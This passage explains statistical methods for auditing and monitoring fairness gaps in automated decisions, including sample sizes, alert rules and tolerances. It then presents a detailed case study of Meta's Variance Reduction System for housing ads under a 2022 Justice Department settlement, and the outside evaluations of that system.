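Updates complicate all these methods, because the evidence collected so far may describe a model that is no longer in use. A full audit can take months, and Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study what an auditor can still establish if the owner replaces the model in the meantime. Earlier work required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the auditor's test cases, which in practice left little room for changes. Ajarra and Basu require only that the gap in selection rates between groups stay the same. The owner tells the auditor which kinds of model it may switch to, and the auditor works out which of them would preserve the gap.

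For a finite list of candidate models, their formula for the number of cases is roughly:

cases = 18 ÷ (margin of error)² × ln(8 × number of candidates ÷ chance of failure)

With a margin of five points, a 5% chance of failure and 1,000 candidates, this gives about 86,000 cases, rising to about 136,000 with a million candidates. These are worst-case figures, but they show that greater precision requires far more additional cases than a longer list does. For model classes with unlimited flexibility, no number of cases is enough.

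The experiments needed much less data. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 points on school data. A two-point error is tolerable when checking for a ten-point gap but not for a three-point one. A new model could also reject each group at the same rate as before, leaving the gap unchanged, while rejecting entirely different people.

### What monitoring tools compute

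Commercial tools often use simpler methods. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* describes the monitor in SageMaker Clarify, part of Amazon's cloud service for building and running models. The customer chooses a measure, such as the difference between two groups' selection rates, and an allowed range, such as −10 to 10 points. On a set schedule, say every two days, the software calculates the measure on the newest data. It also estimates a confidence interval by bootstrapping, or recalculating the measure on many random resamples of those data. It raises an alert only if the whole confidence interval lies outside the allowed range.

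This prevents many false alarms from small samples, but it can be slow. Suppose the true gap is 12 points and each two-day window contains 400 people per group. With a 95% interval, the observed gap must reach about 17 points to trigger an alert, which happens in only about 8% of windows. The average wait for an alert is about three and a half weeks, even though the gap exceeded the limit from the start. A running sum would carry evidence from one window to the next, which Clarify does not do.

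AWS also mistakenly takes any overlap between the interval and the allowed range to mean that the true value is likely within the range. An interval from 9 to 25 points overlaps the range, but the true gap is probably well above 10.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) is an open tool that lets users write a fairness rule in one line and warns them as soon as the measured gap passes a chosen limit. Users can stabilize the estimates when data are scarce, but a basic rule does not account for chance variation.

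The researchers tried the tool on Google Play's moderation decisions for December 2025, which European law requires the company to report. Automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. The daily share for German varied widely and often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. A likely explanation is that the people who moderate German content work from Monday to Friday. A daily alarm on the gap between languages would have gone off during the working week and stopped at weekends, so whoever sets the monitoring window should first know how the system's decisions normally vary over time.

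### When a significant gap is tiny

Very large services have the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a platform makes 10 million decisions about each of two groups and selects 50% of group A and 49.95% of group B. The gap of 0.05 percentage points has a z-score of about 2.2, so it is significant at the usual 5% level, although the impact ratio is 0.999.

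A statistically significant gap rules out only chance as an explanation. The platform could create a gap of this size just by losing the records of one in 500 selected applicants from group B. With 10 million cases per group, small faults in the data are often a more likely explanation than unequal treatment.

An organisation should therefore decide before it looks at the results what the smallest difference that matters is. If it waits, a manager who sees a three-point gap can announce that only gaps above four points count. With a tolerance of two points fixed in advance, a confidence interval has a clear reading:

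| Interval for the gap | Reading |
|---|---|
| 2.6 to 4.0 points | The gap exceeds the tolerance, so act |
| 0.1 to 0.9 points | The gap is probably real but within the tolerance |
| −1.0 to 5.0 points | The data cannot settle it, so collect more |

The betting test can also include a tolerance. The sceptic then wins only if the gap exceeds the tolerance, and detection time depends on how far the true gap exceeds it. With a tolerance of five points, detecting a six-point gap is about as hard as detecting a one-point gap with no tolerance.

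In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited models that predict who has a high income, with a tolerance of five percentage points and at most 4,000 queries per audit. Unlike the betting test, their method has no exact guarantee on errors. When the selection rates of men and women differed by about 17 points, the audits found the violation after about 200 queries on average. When the rates differed by about nine points, it took about 2,400 queries, and 25% to 30% of audits ended without a verdict. When the models' rates of correctly identifying people with high incomes differed by about eight points, 70% to 80% of audits were inconclusive. A regulator that sets a tolerance should expect many inconclusive audits of systems just beyond it, and should say in advance what will happen after an inconclusive audit.

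### Who sets the tolerance

The tolerances in this research are mostly conventions. Narla uses 10 percentage points, AWS gives the same figure as an example, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues use five. None of them derives the number from the harm a gap causes. A fixed gap also means different things at different selection rates. A 10-point gap between rates of 50% and 40% just meets the four-fifths rule, but between 20% and 10% it leaves one group with half the other's chance of selection. Ajarra and Basu note that a valid threshold is hard to set without knowing the social context and the application.

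The number of people affected should also count. In the example with 10 million decisions per group, 5,000 more people from group B would have been selected at group A's rate. For an employer with 1,000 applicants from group B and a ten-point gap, the figure is 100. But the gap lowers each of those applicants' chance of selection by ten percentage points, compared with 0.05 points for each group B user of the platform. The individual loss is the better guide to whether someone has been treated badly, but how much effort a correction deserves depends more on the total. If the decisions concern job interviews and one engineer could remove the gap in a week, preventing 5,000 lost interviews is well worth the effort. If they concern which users see a new button first, probably nobody needs to act.

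A large service could therefore set two limits, one on the gap and one on the estimated number of people harmed, and investigate when the system exceeds either. The second limit should be lower for serious harms, such as an unjustified fraud investigation.

The team that built the model should not set these limits alone, because it has an interest in high ones, as do vendors and deployers. The people affected may want a limit of zero, but no finite amount of data can confirm that a gap is zero. A reasonable arrangement is for the deployer to propose a limit and publish its reasons, for people subject to the system to comment, and for a regulator to have the power to lower it. Amsterdam at least had a council of benefit recipients that could object. A gap within the limit does not excuse rejecting an individual because of race.

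### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is a reason to investigate. The gap that set it off is probably exaggerated, because alarms are most likely in weeks when chance adds to the true gap. The organisation should therefore confirm the gap on new data, with a sample size fixed beforehand. An employer that tests one pair of groups every week at the 5% level gets 2.6 false alarms a year on average. If it requires a second significant result the following week, it gets about one every eight years. However, it also waits a week longer and misses more disparities, since two tests that each have an 80% chance of detecting a gap will both detect it only 64% of the time. When the possible harm is severe, it is better to pause the system first and confirm afterwards.

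Meanwhile, someone should check the measurement. A changed form, a duplicated file or a missing batch of decisions can produce a gap overnight. A very small group can also produce one. In Narla's criminal-justice data, one model's error rates appeared to differ by 100 percentage points between groups, but the test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to about 30 points.

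If the gap is real, the next step is to check whether the mix of cases has changed. Comparing the groups within each job or type of application shows whether the system treats similar cases differently or one group has started submitting harder cases. Either problem may need a remedy, but the remedies would differ. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same saved cases shows whether an update caused the gap, and swapping the names in them shows whether names affect the model's output.

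Correcting a disparity can introduce new errors or widen the gap. For one lending model, Narla's adjustment nearly equalized the predicted default rates for the poorest and richest borrowers, but it did so by raising predicted rates from under 4% to about 40% at every income level, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. For one farm-lending model, the adjustment widened a small gap from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Before a correction goes live, someone should test it on data that wasn't used to design it, and check each group's rates as well as the gap between them.

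Cano and colleagues propose automating the correction with an "enforcer", software that overrides decisions to keep a running average within a target range. In their simplest version, the next result is always favourable if the average is too low and unfavourable if it is too high. This works for the coin tosses they use as a model. In hiring, it would mean accepting or rejecting applicants because of their group's running average, which is unfair to them and probably illegal. Withdrawing the system until someone has found the cause is usually safer, provided the replacement process is not worse.

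The organisation should record each alarm, the checks, the cause if it found one, the decision and who made it, even if it decided to do nothing. After a correction, it should restart the running sum from zero for the new version of the model and keep the old record on file. If most past alarms were false, the limits are too tight or the data are faulty, and the organisation needs the records to tell which.

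## Meta's monitoring of housing ads

In January 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began monitoring its American housing ads for group disparities. This required keeping the right records, estimating people's race, protecting those estimates and collecting enough cases for each ad. The measures and targets of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) are public, as are several outside reviews, so the system is a good test of whether one organisation can meet all these requirements.

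In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department alleged that its targeting tools and delivery software discriminated in housing ads. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and to make the audience that saw each housing ad more like the audience that could have seen it. The 2019 advertising experiments had shown how much these audiences could differ, even when an advertiser targeted everyone.

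### How Meta measures an ad's audience

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Its actual audience is the part of the eligible audience that has seen this ad. Meta counts impressions, or displays of an ad, so a person who sees an ad three times counts three times. A group's eligible share is its share of all the impressions, from every advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of this ad's impressions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that compares them:

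variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

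The baseline depends on how much people use the platforms. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but women see three ads for every two that men see, women's eligible share is 60%. An ad then has no variance if 60% of its impressions go to women. This baseline is defensible, since Meta can't show many ads to a person who rarely opens Facebook, but it means that an ad can have no variance even when women see it more often than men.

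A variance of 10% also allows a lopsided ad. In the example, men received 0.8 times their eligible share and women 1.2 times theirs. That ratio of 0.67 would fail the four-fifths rule, an employment standard, if applied to ads. At a variance of 5%, the ratio would be 0.82, which would pass. Small groups have even less protection. If a group made up 15% of the eligible audience but received 5% of impressions, and another group gained the ten points, the variance would again be 10%, but the first group would have lost two thirds of its share.

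### Adjusting bids without seeing anyone's group

When Meta has a chance to show someone an ad, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta's software usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget. VRS multiplies the bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. Suppose an ad has a bid of 5, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.05. Multiplying the bid by the action rate and adding the quality score gives a total value of 0.15, which loses to a rival ad at 0.18. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total value rises to 0.20 and the ad wins.

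According to Meta (2023), once enough people have seen an ad, the system measures the delivered shares, compares them with the eligible shares and adjusts the bids. It repeats the measurement throughout the campaign. Meta trained the software beforehand by reinforcement learning to find, through trial and error, which adjustments reduce the variance.

The software that adjusts the bids receives the latest totals for each group, with random noise added, and a numerical summary of the person who may see the ad. It doesn't receive that person's sex or estimated race, but the summary must contain something related to both, or the software could not shift the balance between groups. The design therefore makes it harder to learn a person's race from the system, but the system must still treat people differently according to traits correlated with race to correct the skew.

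Meta admits that the system has few chances to correct an ad with few impressions, that measurements arrive late, and that an adjustment to improve the balance by race may worsen it by sex.

### Targets and results

Meta did not have to balance every ad. The targets concern coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. A joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), raised them in three stages during 2023. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. These are the first and last targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with the results from Guidehouse's first review and from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its fifth:

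| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Result, first review | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods, but about one ad in seven still exceeded the 10% limit for race in the summer of 2024. VRS was already running during the first review, so the improvement between the two reviews does not measure how much better VRS is than having no system.

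Ads with fewer than 300 impressions have no target. That is sensible, because a small ad can look unbalanced by luck. If Meta delivered an ad at random to an evenly split audience, the variance by sex would exceed 5% about one time in twelve with 300 impressions, but only about once in 600 with 1,000. (This treats each impression as independent. When the same people see an ad repeatedly, luck matters more.)

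### What the reviewer could check

Meta reported its results to the department and Guidehouse every four months. Meta had proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, and the department had agreed to the choice. If Guidehouse could not verify a report, Meta had to explain why and say how it would fix the problem. If this happened twice in a row, either side could start a dispute procedure that might end in court.

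Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad and the coverage figures, and matched Meta's results exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the impression counts or the group labels, because both calculations started from the totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it built a synthetic dataset that imitated ten days of housing ads and used it to examine how Meta samples users, estimates race and adds noise.

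Meta aims to sample 6,000 users from the eligible audience, which gives a margin of error of at least 1.3 percentage points for a group that makes up half of that audience. Guidehouse considered even 4,500 users ample because a margin of five points requires only 385. A five-point margin is a poor standard here because it is as large as the stricter variance limit. Some samples fell short of their intended size, so Guidehouse examined the effect for ads with a daily sample of 385 users or fewer. It concluded that the possible error was smaller than the amount by which Meta had beaten its targets.

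Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has to infer their race from surnames and postcodes. It assigns a racial label when the probability of one group reaches 50%. Guidehouse found that the coverage figures were sensitive to this cutoff but accepted 50% because others commonly use it, which is weak support for a number that affects the result. Labels assigned this way can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is, and only a comparison with users who had stated their race would show which happens in housing ads.

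The differential privacy noise probably made Meta's results look slightly worse. Noise pushes some ads over a variance limit and others under it, and more ads lay just under the limits than just over them. However, Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which can make an ad with few impressions look more balanced than it is. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not disclose the strength of the noise in its public documents or to the reviewer. But Guidehouse writes that the agreement on targets defines the settings, and it worked from that agreement, so it probably knew them. Imana and colleagues also question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same guess about race.

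The figures exclude some impressions, such as those of users whose sex or area is unknown, or who live in areas with too few people to estimate race. Guidehouse judged these omissions too small to affect compliance.

Guidehouse did not run its own ads and received no information about costs. The settlement let it request anything it needed to verify the targets, and disputes could go to the court as a last resort. But the targets concern only variance, so a reviewer with full access could have verified them without learning how many people saw each ad or what advertisers paid.

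### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues filled part of this gap by buying ads in pairs. Both ads in a pair had the same content, budget and type of audience, but the researchers declared only one of them a housing ad, which turns VRS on. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, education, insurance and financial services instead. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers ran 36 pairs, using six ads and three audiences, with separate runs for sex and race.

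Meta does not tell advertisers the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's voter file. They took Black voters from one set of media markets and White voters from another, which let them tell a viewer's race from their location.

VRS brought the variance for race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was much less to correct for sex, since the variance without VRS was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases (83%), close to the 84.5% that Meta had to reach. Eighteen runs of six hand-picked ads cannot represent all housing ads, but the result suggests that Meta could have come close to its target for sex while changing very little.

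The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivered shares of the ads with VRS on. Those ads were bound to look close to a baseline made from their own average. A separate check makes this less worrying, because about 43% of the listed voters whom Meta matched to accounts were Black, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%.

Ads with VRS had the better balance, but they reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. With a fixed budget these are nearly the same finding, since reaching a tenth fewer people makes each about 11% more expensive to reach. The two ads in a pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore explain the difference in any one pair, though it is less likely to explain an average over 36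 pairs.

### The case for the system and against its metric

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced in January 2023 that VRS would "substantially reduce" the variances in housing ads. The department also valued the agreement as a precedent, because no court had overseen Meta's ad targeting and delivery before, and hoped other companies would take note. Meta had already stopped housing advertisers from targeting ads by age, sex or postcode, but it argued for going further because people's interests and activity can still skew who sees an ad. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's deputy general counsel, added that the company could not wait for experts to agree on a definition of fairness.

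The paired ads support the department's prediction, at least for race. Imana and colleagues' main objection is that lower variance does not necessarily mean better access to housing ads, and the formula confirms this.

Meta's variance measure counts impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance, because each group received half the impressions. Measuring variance by the number of people reached would solve this, and Meta already reports that number to advertisers.

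The formula also uses only shares, so Meta can meet a target by showing an ad to fewer people. Suppose an ad gets 900 impressions among women and 600 among men, against an even baseline. Cutting the women's impressions to 600 removes the variance without increasing the men's. The researchers saw something like this with the hair-product ad, which reached fewer people in both groups they compared in four of its six runs. Users may lose less than this suggests, because another ad fills the empty slot and may also be for housing. Still, a variance target could easily come with a rule that total reach must not fall.

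Finally, an ad with 1,001 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. Imana and colleagues tested how much this could matter on about 33,000 American political ads, which they assumed to vary in size much as housing ads do. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of such ads, as the 81% target for race would allow, 79% of all impressions would escape correction. Nobody has shown that Meta does this. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since 85.5% of ads above 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. But neither figure is specific to the very largest ads, which Guidehouse could have checked separately because it had the impression counts for each ad.

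*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a summary of the research for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that VRS does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of traits. Omitting combinations can hide large disparities. If an ad's eligible audience were evenly split by sex and by race, and half of the impressions went to Black women and half to White men, VRS would show no variance by sex or by race, although no Black man or White woman had seen the ad.

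Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, dividing the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In most of 36 comparisons with VRS, this reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person, so balanced delivery does not have to cost as much as it does under VRS. However, the researchers knew each voter's race from the voter file. To do the same for ordinary advertisers, Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race and run separate housing campaigns for each race, which is a more intrusive use of the data and might itself invite a discrimination claim. VRS may cost advertisers more partly because it keeps each user's group out of the decision.

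### After court oversight

The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced an extension, or whether VRS still runs.

Public reporting had stopped long before the settlement's term ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reviews, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. Reviews were due every four months, so five more reporting periods should have ended before the term did. Guidehouse may have sent those reviews to the department privately, since the settlement requires it to deliver them to the department and Meta but not to publish them. In December 2023 Meta promised on Austin's page to post future reports there, but the page shows no update since.

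Meta's limits on targeting have lasted longer. Its developer guide *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still barred housing advertisers from choosing their audience by sex or postcode. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded in September that Meta's rules still covered housing ads. Those rules limit what advertisers may choose but don't cover how Meta delivers the ads.

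Meta extended the VRS to job and credit ads in 2023 without binding targets, and those ads provide the best evidence about a voluntary VRS. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, with three audiences each time. Black users received 43% to 44% of its impressions when it was declared as a housing ad and 55% to 60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, which is not far below the 60% to 65% they received without VRS. This is only one ad, but the result suggests that the correction was much weaker where no agreement required it.

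Outsiders can still test whether the system works for housing. The 18 race pairs in the original test cost about $720 in advertising and showed a clear effect with about 1,500 impressions per ad. Repeating them would show whether declaring an ad as housing still changes who sees it.
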